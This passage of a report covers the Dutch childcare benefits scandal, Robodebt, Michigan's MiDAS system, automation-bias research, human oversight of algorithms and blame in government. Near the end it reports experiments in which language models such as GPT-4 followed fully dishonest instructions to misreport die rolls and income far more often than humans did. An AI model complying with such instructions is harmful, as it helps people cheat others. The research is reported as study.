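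Ministers had little help in seeing a pattern. Officials usually presented the complaints as cases of fraud at a particular childcare agency, and routine reports tracked totals and targets. Divided responsibility made the pattern even harder to see. The Finance Ministry thought that a softer approach needed a change in the law, which was the responsibility of Social Affairs. Asscher, the Social Affairs minister, referred MPs back to Finance. Departing ministers barely mentioned the subject to their successors.

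### Sandra Palmen's memo

An official in the Benefits department gave it an unusually clear warning. In September 2016 Sandra Palmen became the department's first technical coordinator, a post meant to strengthen its specialist expertise, including on complex cases. Later that year a manager asked her to look into the CAF 11 case, which the Ombudsman had begun to investigate.

On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the department had stopped a CAF 11 family's payments without due care. Palmen wrote her memo two days later. She still thought the case against the agency itself was strong, but said the department had undermined it by using the wrong legal ground and violating legal principles. She advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaints and offer compensation through a settlement in which the parents would give up further appeals.

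Palmen also told the managers to rethink how the department worked. She asked how it had been able to investigate without work instructions, cut off 300 people in this way and leave objections untouched for two years. She wrote that the department had acted reprehensibly. She expected the Ombudsman to be very critical, and warned that the matter would reach the junior minister if the managers did not adopt his recommendations.

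Palmen sent the memo to her manager on 13 March. Another member of the management team read it, wrote back that the impact was alarming and that the director had to know as soon as possible, and suggested one change. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal to the Council of State and that she would have advised against it. In the version the director received, the sentence read only that the department could or should have made a different choice.

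The managers discussed the memo briefly at an away day on 14 March. They responded by starting work on better decision procedures and setting up a group to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. But the group insisted that parents produce evidence before getting any compensation. The lawyer objected that such demands had already caused many problems. The group also opposed Palmen's settlement, on the grounds that parents would lose their right to appeal. The lawyer, who wanted a single sum for all her clients, suspended the talks in June. Palmen had left the department in May, partly because the managers had decided against having her post report directly to one of them.

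The director did not show the memo to the head of the tax authority, preferring to wait for the Ombudsman's findings. In September 2017, a month after the Ombudsman published them, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

### How the memo resurfaced

The memo had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody filed it with the management team's papers. PwC traced how successive searches then failed to find it.

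| When | Who was looking | Why they did not get or use the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | The tax authority's IT auditors | They searched the names of files and folders, not their contents |
| June 2019 | Officials preparing briefings for Snel | A draft factsheet mentioned the memo, but a different factsheet replaced it |
| November 2019 | RTL Nieuws, through a freedom of information request | It had asked for advice sent to the junior minister |
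| March 2020 | The government's audit service | It heard of the memo two days before publishing and judged it outside its criteria |
| August 2020 | An official collecting papers for the parliamentary committee | The memo had not reached the tax authority's deputy head or anyone above |

In June 2019, Snel asked whether anyone had doubted the CAF 11 case earlier, and Palmen sent her memo to a colleague that same day. The next day, an official asked another not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was to keep the reconstruction of the memo's history clean. PwC found no clear explanation for the change of factsheet. Interviewees thought it probably happened because the memo had never reached the top of the ministry.

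Officials applied much the same test in 2020. It is a reasonable way to find out what ministers knew, but it excludes the papers that would show where a warning stopped before reaching them.

MPs eventually found the reference in the archived draft and asked for the memo in October 2020. The ministry sent them a redacted copy, then released the full text on 4 December, after the memo's legal advice had come out at a public hearing.

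PwC interviewed 38 people and had access to the digital data of 53. It found that 24 employees had received the memo by email before mid-October 2020, but found no sign that Snel, Hoekstra or the ministry's two most senior officials had. The search was incomplete because one former manager refused an interview and Snel did not let PwC examine his private phone, which he said held no work correspondence.

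Several interviewees told PwC that the memo mattered little by 2019, because the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report had already made its contents known. That seems fair, but Palmen wrote the memo in March 2017, five months before the Ombudsman's report. Even then, Wiebes might not have acted on her advice, given what he told parliament after that report came out.

### What the second inquiry found

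After the 2020 committee established what had happened, a second committee, with the powers of a full parliamentary inquiry, investigated how it could have happened. The resulting House of Representatives report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), held all three branches of government responsible. It found that cabinet and parliament had made bad laws and failed to fix them, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had not protected people.

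The committee strongly criticised parliament, where MPs had passed the flawed laws and, together with journalists, had pushed for a tougher line on fraud. It also examined the risk profiling that the first committee had left aside, and found that risk-based checks across social security and benefits had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

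It warned that "it could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying patterns were still in place. Its recommendations included giving people a right to personal contact with the government and abolishing the benefits system.

### Where redress stands in 2026

Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims. In October 2026 she answered an MP's questions about new delays (Palmen-Schlangen, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Moinat over een artikel in Trouw*).

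Palmen has also had to explain why parliament was kept waiting for information. The ministry had rediscovered a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents on the scandal, and Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) reported that in August the cabinet expressed regret for not telling MPs sooner. According to *En maar blijven liegen*, an account by the opinion site Joop of documents obtained by RTL Nieuws, officials had known of problems with the vault since mid-2025. In September 2025 they advised internally against mentioning the vault in a letter to the inspectorate for government information, which heard about it only in April 2026. Drimble's *Palmen over debacle rond datakluis* (2026) reported that Palmen blamed herself for the delay in telling parliament and admitted that she had failed to act at several points. Opposition MPs called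 for a criminal investigation, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026).

The government has finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' claims, according to its progress letter, published by 1848.nl as *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for additional damage are moving much more slowly. Four in five victims choose to claim through a foundation called SGH, which completes about 300 cases a month; it would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make all its offers by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By October the government was expected to miss that date, and State Secretary Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's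 *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion and thousands of objections are still pending, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

Who counts as a victim is also disputed. The government first expected several thousand but has compensated 44,000 people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had received €30,000 or more without good reason (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). These parents qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their allowance without first writing to give them a chance to respond. Officials had warned from the start that many did get such letters, and the government's audit service confirmed in 2026 that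 records of the letters existed and were accurate. NRC's sources said that successive junior ministers had blocked the use of these records for fear of seeming to treat parents unfairly again.

The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It said the records were widely assumed to be incomplete, so it had decided to believe the parents, and that nobody could count the mistakes without reassessing every file. The figure of 20,000 rests on seven unnamed sources. A letter also shows only that a parent had a chance to respond, and many parents responded without success. But neither point explains why the ministry did not use the records. Ignoring the warnings also delayed help for genuine victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry will not ask for any of the money back.

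## Do officials correct machine advice or defer to it?

Putting a person between the computer and the decision is an obvious remedy for scandals like Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair, but it works only if that person notices when the computer is wrong. Researchers have tested whether police officers, benefits advisers, army cadets and others do notice. The results are hard to compare, partly because people use "automation bias" for three different failures.

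Sometimes nobody reviews the output, so officials neither correct it nor defer to it. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in Robodebt's online phase, a passage that Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) quote in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*.

In automation bias proper, a person does look, but accepts the output despite the evidence against it.

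In **selective adherence**, an official accepts the machine's advice when it fits a prejudice and ignores it otherwise. Such an official may overrule the machine often, so a manager who only counts overrides could mistake prejudice for careful review.

Adding a reviewer helps only where there was no reviewer before. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it could worsen selective adherence by giving officials an excuse to reject advice they dislike.

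### Experiments before chatbots

In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

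In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare scandal, which the researchers suspected had made officials more alert to discrimination.

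These results show that participants gave algorithmic advice no more weight than expert advice. They do not show that participants rejected bad advice, because people who accepted it from both sources would produce the same result. Ministers already depend heavily on papers they cannot check, so the results offer only limited reassurance.

Dutch police officers behaved rather like the participants in the second experiment. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes a two-by-two experiment with a realistic mock system for predictive policing. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. An officer with sound intuition could therefore correct a faulty system, but a fair system would do little to correct an officer's prejudice. The prejudice would be even harder to spot if the system also favoured what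 its user wanted to believe, a possibility that *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* explores in a theoretical model.

Training may help officials judge how far to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer, so the researchers could directly measure how far the advice moved them. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, meaning that it more closely matched how much trust the advice deserved.

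West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this contributed to the result, though they admit they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and expecting to use such systems in combat gives them a strong reason to pay attention.

### What happens with language models

A language model can give advice on almost any subject in the same confident tone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that users who cannot verify claims in a field can do little to judge whether such advice is valid.

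*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Government staff decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 got no suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, to simulate chatbots that were between 53 and 100 per cent accurate.

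On average the suggestions helped. The control group got 49 per cent of the questions right. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots (53 to 73 per cent accurate) got 57 per cent, and those with the best (at least 96 per cent accurate) got 76 per cent. But the average conceals what happened when a suggestion was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

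| Difficulty | Right answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The top row shows the most worrying result, although it is based on only four questions. Most caseworkers could answer these questions unaided, yet a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by more than half.

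The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). Their main problem seems to have been telling good suggestions from bad ones, which a general instruction to trust the chatbot either more or less would not have fixed.

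The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, while a caseworker with a real client could open the policy manual. But 37 per cent of participants failed an attention check, and the researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested their language model with officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The model suggested points to investigate and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer, which the officials could edit. In a randomised trial on real past cases, officials rated the system highly, and their work with it was substantially better than the historical record, but no better or faster than that of colleagues in the trial who had no AI. Presumably, taking part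 in the trial made both groups more careful. The trial measured usefulness rather than deference, but it suggests that users' approval is a poor basis for judging an adviser.

The way a system presents its advice can affect how well people use it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment on people flagging illegal content online. It compared a conventional recommendation and explanation with "evaluative" assistance, which is meant to help users weigh the options themselves. People who had evaluative assistance made more accurate decisions and handled the AI's errors better. Conventional assistance led to faster decisions when the AI was right, and neither kind improved the reasons people wrote for their reports.

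In that experiment, suggestions that were wrong but nearly right did the most damage, and completely off-topic ones did the least. Policy papers offer many opportunities for errors that are nearly right. A plausible sentence in an otherwise ordinary proposal misled the Australian cabinet committee by saying that Robodebt would not change how officials assessed income.

None of these experiments involved ministers, so applying them to a cabinet takes some guesswork. The OECD warns that civil servants who design policy with AI may develop both automation bias and selective adherence, and says more research is needed. AlgorithmWatch, in the *Summary* of its inquiry into chatbots and government, calls chatbots' influence through people in power "important, but under-considered".

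### Michigan's fraud findings

The evidence from Michigan covers tens of thousands of real decisions. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, an article in the science magazine Undark, draws on lawyers and court documents to describe how it worked. MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants, flagged possible fraud, and sent questionnaires to an online mailbox that claimants might have had no reason to check. They had ten days to respond before a letter told them they faced a fraud charge. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

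Most cases went from start to finish without human review, but staff handled some of them. The agency later re-examined the cases in which people had not appealed. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency gave the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
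| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93 per cent, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported while the review was still under way. That figure covered 22,427 fully automated cases, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, so it does not describe all the system's decisions.

Cases involving an investigator were reversed about half as often as those without one. This is some evidence that investigators caught errors, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and those it sent to investigators may have differed from the start. Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most reversed cases, they had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

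Even so, investigators had taken part in about 9,900 fraud findings that the agency later reversed. The way the agency used wage records may explain many of these reversals. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. According to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), in 72 per cent of those reversals the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and inferred from the average that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefit.

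This is much the same mistake as Robodebt's, but with income averaged over a quarter instead of a year. An investigator who followed the agency's usual practice would have had no reason to regard the average as an error. It took an outside body, the US Department of Labor, to disallow it. Reviewers can catch a case that departs from the rule, but they are much less likely to notice that the rule itself, which is what a cabinet decides, is wrong.

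The agency stopped relying on the computer alone to make fraud findings in August 2015. The people accused waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

### When review adds as many errors as it removes

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Suppose, as an illustration, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones, but also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 sound ones:

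Wrong recommendations missed: 50 × 0.60 = 30

Sound recommendations overturned: 950 × 0.02 = 19

Errors after review: 30 + 19 = 49

Without review, there would have been 50 errors. All the work of review reduced that to 49, and a person has now signed off on each of them.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

(share wrong × share of those caught) > (share sound × share of those overturned)

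In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so the reviewer barely breaks even. The result depends heavily on how good the machine is. With the same reviewer:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Missed | Sound ones overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 20 | 12 | about 20 | about 32 |

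The reviewer removes about a third of a poor system's errors but increases a good system's errors by more than half. In practice that increase might be even larger, because reviewers may become less vigilant as a system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

This arithmetic weights all errors equally. If the 20 errors the reviewer caught in the first example included a scheme like Robodebt, the review would have been well worth doing. The finding about near misses gives some hope that people do better with gross errors. But an error can look small and still have enormous consequences, as the omission of averaging from the Robodebt proposal did.

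### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Many governments make human review a condition of using algorithms in important decisions. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks this often makes matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having someone approve the output without really looking at it. Others require that officials be free to use their discretion, or that they exercise "meaningful" oversight, a phrase none of the policies defines.

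The first step of Green's two-step argument is evidence that people are bad at this kind of oversight. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges make the opposite error, often overriding risk-score recommendations to release defendants, and some are harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. The West Point results are encouraging about training, but Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

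He concludes from this that a rule requiring human oversight gives false reassurance. Politicians and the public accept a system they would otherwise have questioned, and when it fails, the blame moves from the leaders who chose it to the front-line official who approved its output.

Green's example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may inform only decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. Similarly, he argues that if officials constantly have to overrule a system, the agency should improve it or stop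 using it.

The second step seems right wherever the first one holds. But the evidence for the first is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests, as he partly acknowledges. He cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which found that child-welfare screening staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's erroneous scores. Michigan's lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator also suggests that people can correct machine errors, though this evidence is weaker.

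Defenders of human review can answer Green by specifying when it works. Reviewers need enough time, information that does not come from the machine, the authority to overrule it, and feedback on whether they were right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises studies which found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. The Los Angeles caseworkers lacked independent information when they could not open the manual, and authority is of little use without such information. The argument for feedback rests more on common sense, since it is hard to learn when to trust a system without finding out when it was wrong.

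Green could accept most of this. He does not want to abolish human review, but he thinks agencies should have to produce evidence that it works, and then obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The remaining disagreement is about how often a busy government office could meet those conditions.

### What a minister has to work with

**Authority** is the only condition ministers clearly meet. A cabinet can reject a proposal or send it back, whoever or whatever drafted the advice. But a minister who doubts a colleague's paper has to persuade the rest of the committee or accept the result, so this authority helps less than it might.

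Ministers have little time. Those who approved Robodebt worked mainly from summaries, in long meetings with many other proposals to settle. People rely too heavily on machines under these conditions.

Ministers also get independent information, from other departments' comments and from constituents, journalists and their own parties. But on Robodebt, the other departments were commenting on the same misleading paper. If those departments also used the same AI system to write their comments, several apparently separate opinions could contain the same error. Letters from the public can reveal what a paper leaves out, although Lodewijk Asscher did not learn from Dutch parents' letters how widespread the trouble was.

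Feedback on ministers' decisions comes slowly and often reaches someone else. The Solicitor-General's advice on Robodebt came more than four years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme, long after Scott Morrison had left the social services portfolio. A caseworker might handle enough similar cases to learn a chatbot's weaknesses, but a minister makes fewer decisions, most of them unlike the last, and may never find out which advice was wrong.

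*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others, and describes this as important for decision-makers who are publicly visible or elected. Ministers have to answer for the cabinet's decisions, but cabinet confidentiality usually prevents voters from learning which of them questioned the advice.

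## Who answers when many people and a machine produce one result?

Ministers answer to the public for what a cabinet decides, but dozens of people may have shaped the paper in front of them. The "problem of many hands" that Bovens describes got its name from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many officials contribute to a decision, in different ways.
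2. Each of them knows only part of what the others know and do.
3. No single contribution produces the result by itself.
4. People deserve blame for a result only if they helped to cause it, and did so neither under compulsion nor in ignorance.
5. So every official has an excuse, and nobody seems to deserve blame for the result.

Thompson does not accept the conclusion, but he also rejects the usual ways around it. One is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, but Thompson (2014) writes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and the search for anyone else responsible often stops. Another is to hold only the organisation responsible, which means that its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

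The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a contribution can help to cause a result without being decisive. Suppose a committee of five approves a scheme unanimously when three votes would have been enough. Each member can truthfully say that the scheme would have passed without them. If that were an excuse, a unanimous committee would be less responsible than one that split three to two, which is absurd. Braham and van Hees (2009) likewise argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for what a group does.

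It also helps to describe the result more narrowly. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, investigators may find nobody who caused "the environmental harm", but they can often find out who skipped the usual safety precautions. Similarly, no official caused all of Robodebt's false debts, but Mark Withnell had a sentence about averaging taken out of a cabinet paper.

Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Thompson argues that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Legal advice held up in one department over Christmas is surely one of these. Scott Morrison relied on a version of this excuse in 2026, when he said that "the departmental advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, 2026). Whether it excuses him depends on how much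 checking a competent minister should do, and the two Australian commissions disagreed about that.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for a result, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for Robodebt looks fragmented, since Withnell misled another department, Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman, and others failed to ask for legal advice. An inquiry that looked for one person to blame for the whole scheme would find nobody and might wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible.

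Thompson concedes that a large organisation can do more harm than its members could fairly answer for, even when investigators add up all their faults. One lie at one meeting is serious, but far less so than false debts for some 433,000 people.

### Where the blame goes when there is a machine

When a machine contributes to a result, the people involved have better excuses. The machine cannot fittingly be blamed, and the people around it may not know how it arrived at its output, but the public still wants someone to blame.

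The person closest to the failure often answers for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the reactor's water level, and the readings the operators did have suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error". The operators had made errors, but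 so had the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter.

A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested the company was probably not at fault but the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later cleared Uber of criminal liability, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

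Blame can also go to the machine. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and a *New York Times* headline blamed a "computer mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they could not see the malfunction, and because the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones tend to form quickly, while the facts are still unclear and the operator is the most visible person.

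Robodebt fits this account fairly well. It went wrong slowly, and its online phase had no operator to blame. The nearest human was the welfare recipient, who had to disprove the computer's figure and could be blamed for not replying.

### The "mutant algorithm"

England's exam grades in 2020 are a less clear case. The government had cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide university places, because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to grade and rank their pupils, then used a statistical model to bring the grades into line with each school's past results. The model lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades. After days of protest, the government abandoned the model and let pupils have their teachers' grades.

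Later that August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But in March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years. Teachers as a group graded generously, so any model that met this aim would have had to lower many grades. Ofqual could have chosen a better way to decide whose grades to lower, but the aim itself was political.

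Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned the day before Johnson's remark. On the day he made it, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior official in the education department, would leave early. Williamson kept his post for another year.

Johnson blamed the machine, but officials lost their jobs. The episode vindicated the judgement of the teachers, who were closest to the pupils. The crumple zone was in the middle, among officials senior enough for their departure to look like accountability. The episode also suggests that a politician can blame a machine within days, without a long investigation like the one in the Therac-25 case.

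### Who paid a personal price

In Australia, the formal judgements were against officials. The Australian Public Service Commission examined sixteen people over Robodebt and reported in September 2024 that twelve had breached the code of conduct, on 97 occasions. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, were former secretaries of the Department of Human Services and together committed 25 of the breaches. The other ten remain unnamed.

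Only four of the twelve still worked in the public service. The recommended penalties for them included reprimands, fines and demotions, and one of them retired before the penalty took effect. The other eight had left, so nobody could penalise them, but for five years they must disclose the finding, if asked, when they seek public service work. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*, the Royal Commission had referred only people who could still face a sanction. Ministers and agency heads added the others to the investigation. Parliament amended the law in August 2024 to settle a dispute over whether former secretaries could be investigated.

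The ministers had no posts left to lose. Their government had lost the election of May 2022, before the Royal Commission even existed.

In the Netherlands, politicians faced the consequences, and much sooner. Menno Snel resigned as junior finance minister in December 2019. In January 2021, a month after the parliamentary committee's report, Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned. Eric Wiebes left the government immediately, and Lodewijk Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. That same month, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, which the finance ministry had reported to them.

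The Dutch resignations came only two months before a general election, and most ministers stayed on as caretakers, so they were a weaker form of accountability than they appear. Rutte won the election and formed another cabinet in January 2022. This is close to the ritual Thompson describes, although it was more than a ritual for Wiebes and Asscher. The Australian process was slower and less dramatic, but it established in much more detail which official had done what. That detail is more useful to anyone trying to prevent a repetition. Thompson criticises the American commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for declining to name individuals, because reformers then could not tell which jobs needed redesigning.

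### Careless but not corrupt

Australian law separates several kinds of wrongdoing that the public may regard as one.

| Standard | What it takes | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Carelessness can be enough | Penalties, but only for current staff |
| Anti-corruption law | Dishonesty, partiality or another abuse of office, on the balance of probabilities | A public finding, and possibly a referral to prosecutors |
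| Criminal law | An offence proved beyond reasonable doubt, with admissible evidence | Conviction |

The corruption test depends on whether conduct "adversely affects" the honest or impartial exercise of official powers. In 2015 the High Court held that similar words in a state law cover damage to the honesty of an official's work but not to its quality. The National Anti-Corruption Commission followed this reading, so even serious maladministration did not count as corruption.

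The code of conduct inquiry found that Campbell had breached the code, but the breaches carried no penalty because she had left the public service. It found that in 2017 she failed to ensure that her department sought legal advice on the scheme and allowed a culture in which people could not properly raise problems. It also found that she had averaging restarted when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. It did not uphold the allegation that she had misled cabinet, and the anti-corruption body found no corruption.

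There are good reasons to distinguish serious mistakes from corruption. If every bad mistake counted as corruption, officials would have even more reason to hide mistakes, and the word would lose its meaning. But machine advice is likely to produce more serious mistakes that involve no corruption. A public servant who believes a language model's wrong summary and passes it on has at worst been careless. Investigators eventually found people who had deceived others over Robodebt, but a similar failure caused by an AI cabinet adviser might involve no deception.

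### Does delegating to a machine reduce blame?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 people at a German university in 2019, before chatbots were in common use. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether another person's payment would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The researchers set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people did. For each possible outcome, participants then said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person whose choice affected them, up to €4 either way.

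When things went well, who had done the work made no significant difference. When things went badly, people in the machine group received an average of €0.85 if they had relied on themselves and €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm. In the human group, the corresponding averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine deflects blame. The effect was about 44 cents and barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). A significant effect in one group and none in the other also does not establish that the groups differ. Participants did not seem to expect any leniency, since the difference between the 56 per cent who delegated to the algorithm and the 46 per cent who delegated to a person could also be due to chance.

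*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that people punished selfish decisions less harshly when an adviser had recommended them, and that the reduction was the same for AI and human advisers. People also regarded selfish decision-makers as more responsible when the advice had come from an AI than from a human. If voters think the same way, a minister would gain nothing by blaming an AI cabinet adviser instead of a department. But the findings may not apply to ministers, who can claim that the advice looked sound, because a selfish choice in a laboratory is easier to recognise as wrong.

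### Does it encourage misconduct?

The evidence here is stronger. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a set of 13 experiments published in *Nature*, used a task in which people privately see the roll of a die and are paid according to the number they report. In the first main study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it. They instructed the machine in one of three ways, and the researchers counted how many people remained honest:

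| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following rules the participant wrote out | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal, on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without spelling out the dishonesty. The sums were tiny, at most six cents a roll. Some participants may have seen the dial as part of a game, but changing its labels made little difference.

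Ministers usually ask for a result, such as savings or an option that does not need new legislation, and leave the method to others. The officials who designed Robodebt acted on a supposed wish of this kind, which nobody could trace to the minister.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. They found no evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more often, but the AI agents complied more often with dishonest instructions. In a summary with the same title, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that 42 per cent of human agents complied with fully dishonest instructions, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, even though the humans earned a bonus for complying. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent.

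The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance figures are weak evidence about current ones. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls reduced cheating considerably, but people can only forbid misconduct they anticipate. The finding about vague goals is likely to hold for longer because it concerns people.

### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think that AI can leave nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to be blamed on the usual grounds. John Danaher, whose work Feier and colleagues discuss, adds that people will still want to punish somebody and may pick a scapegoat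 if there is no suitable culprit.

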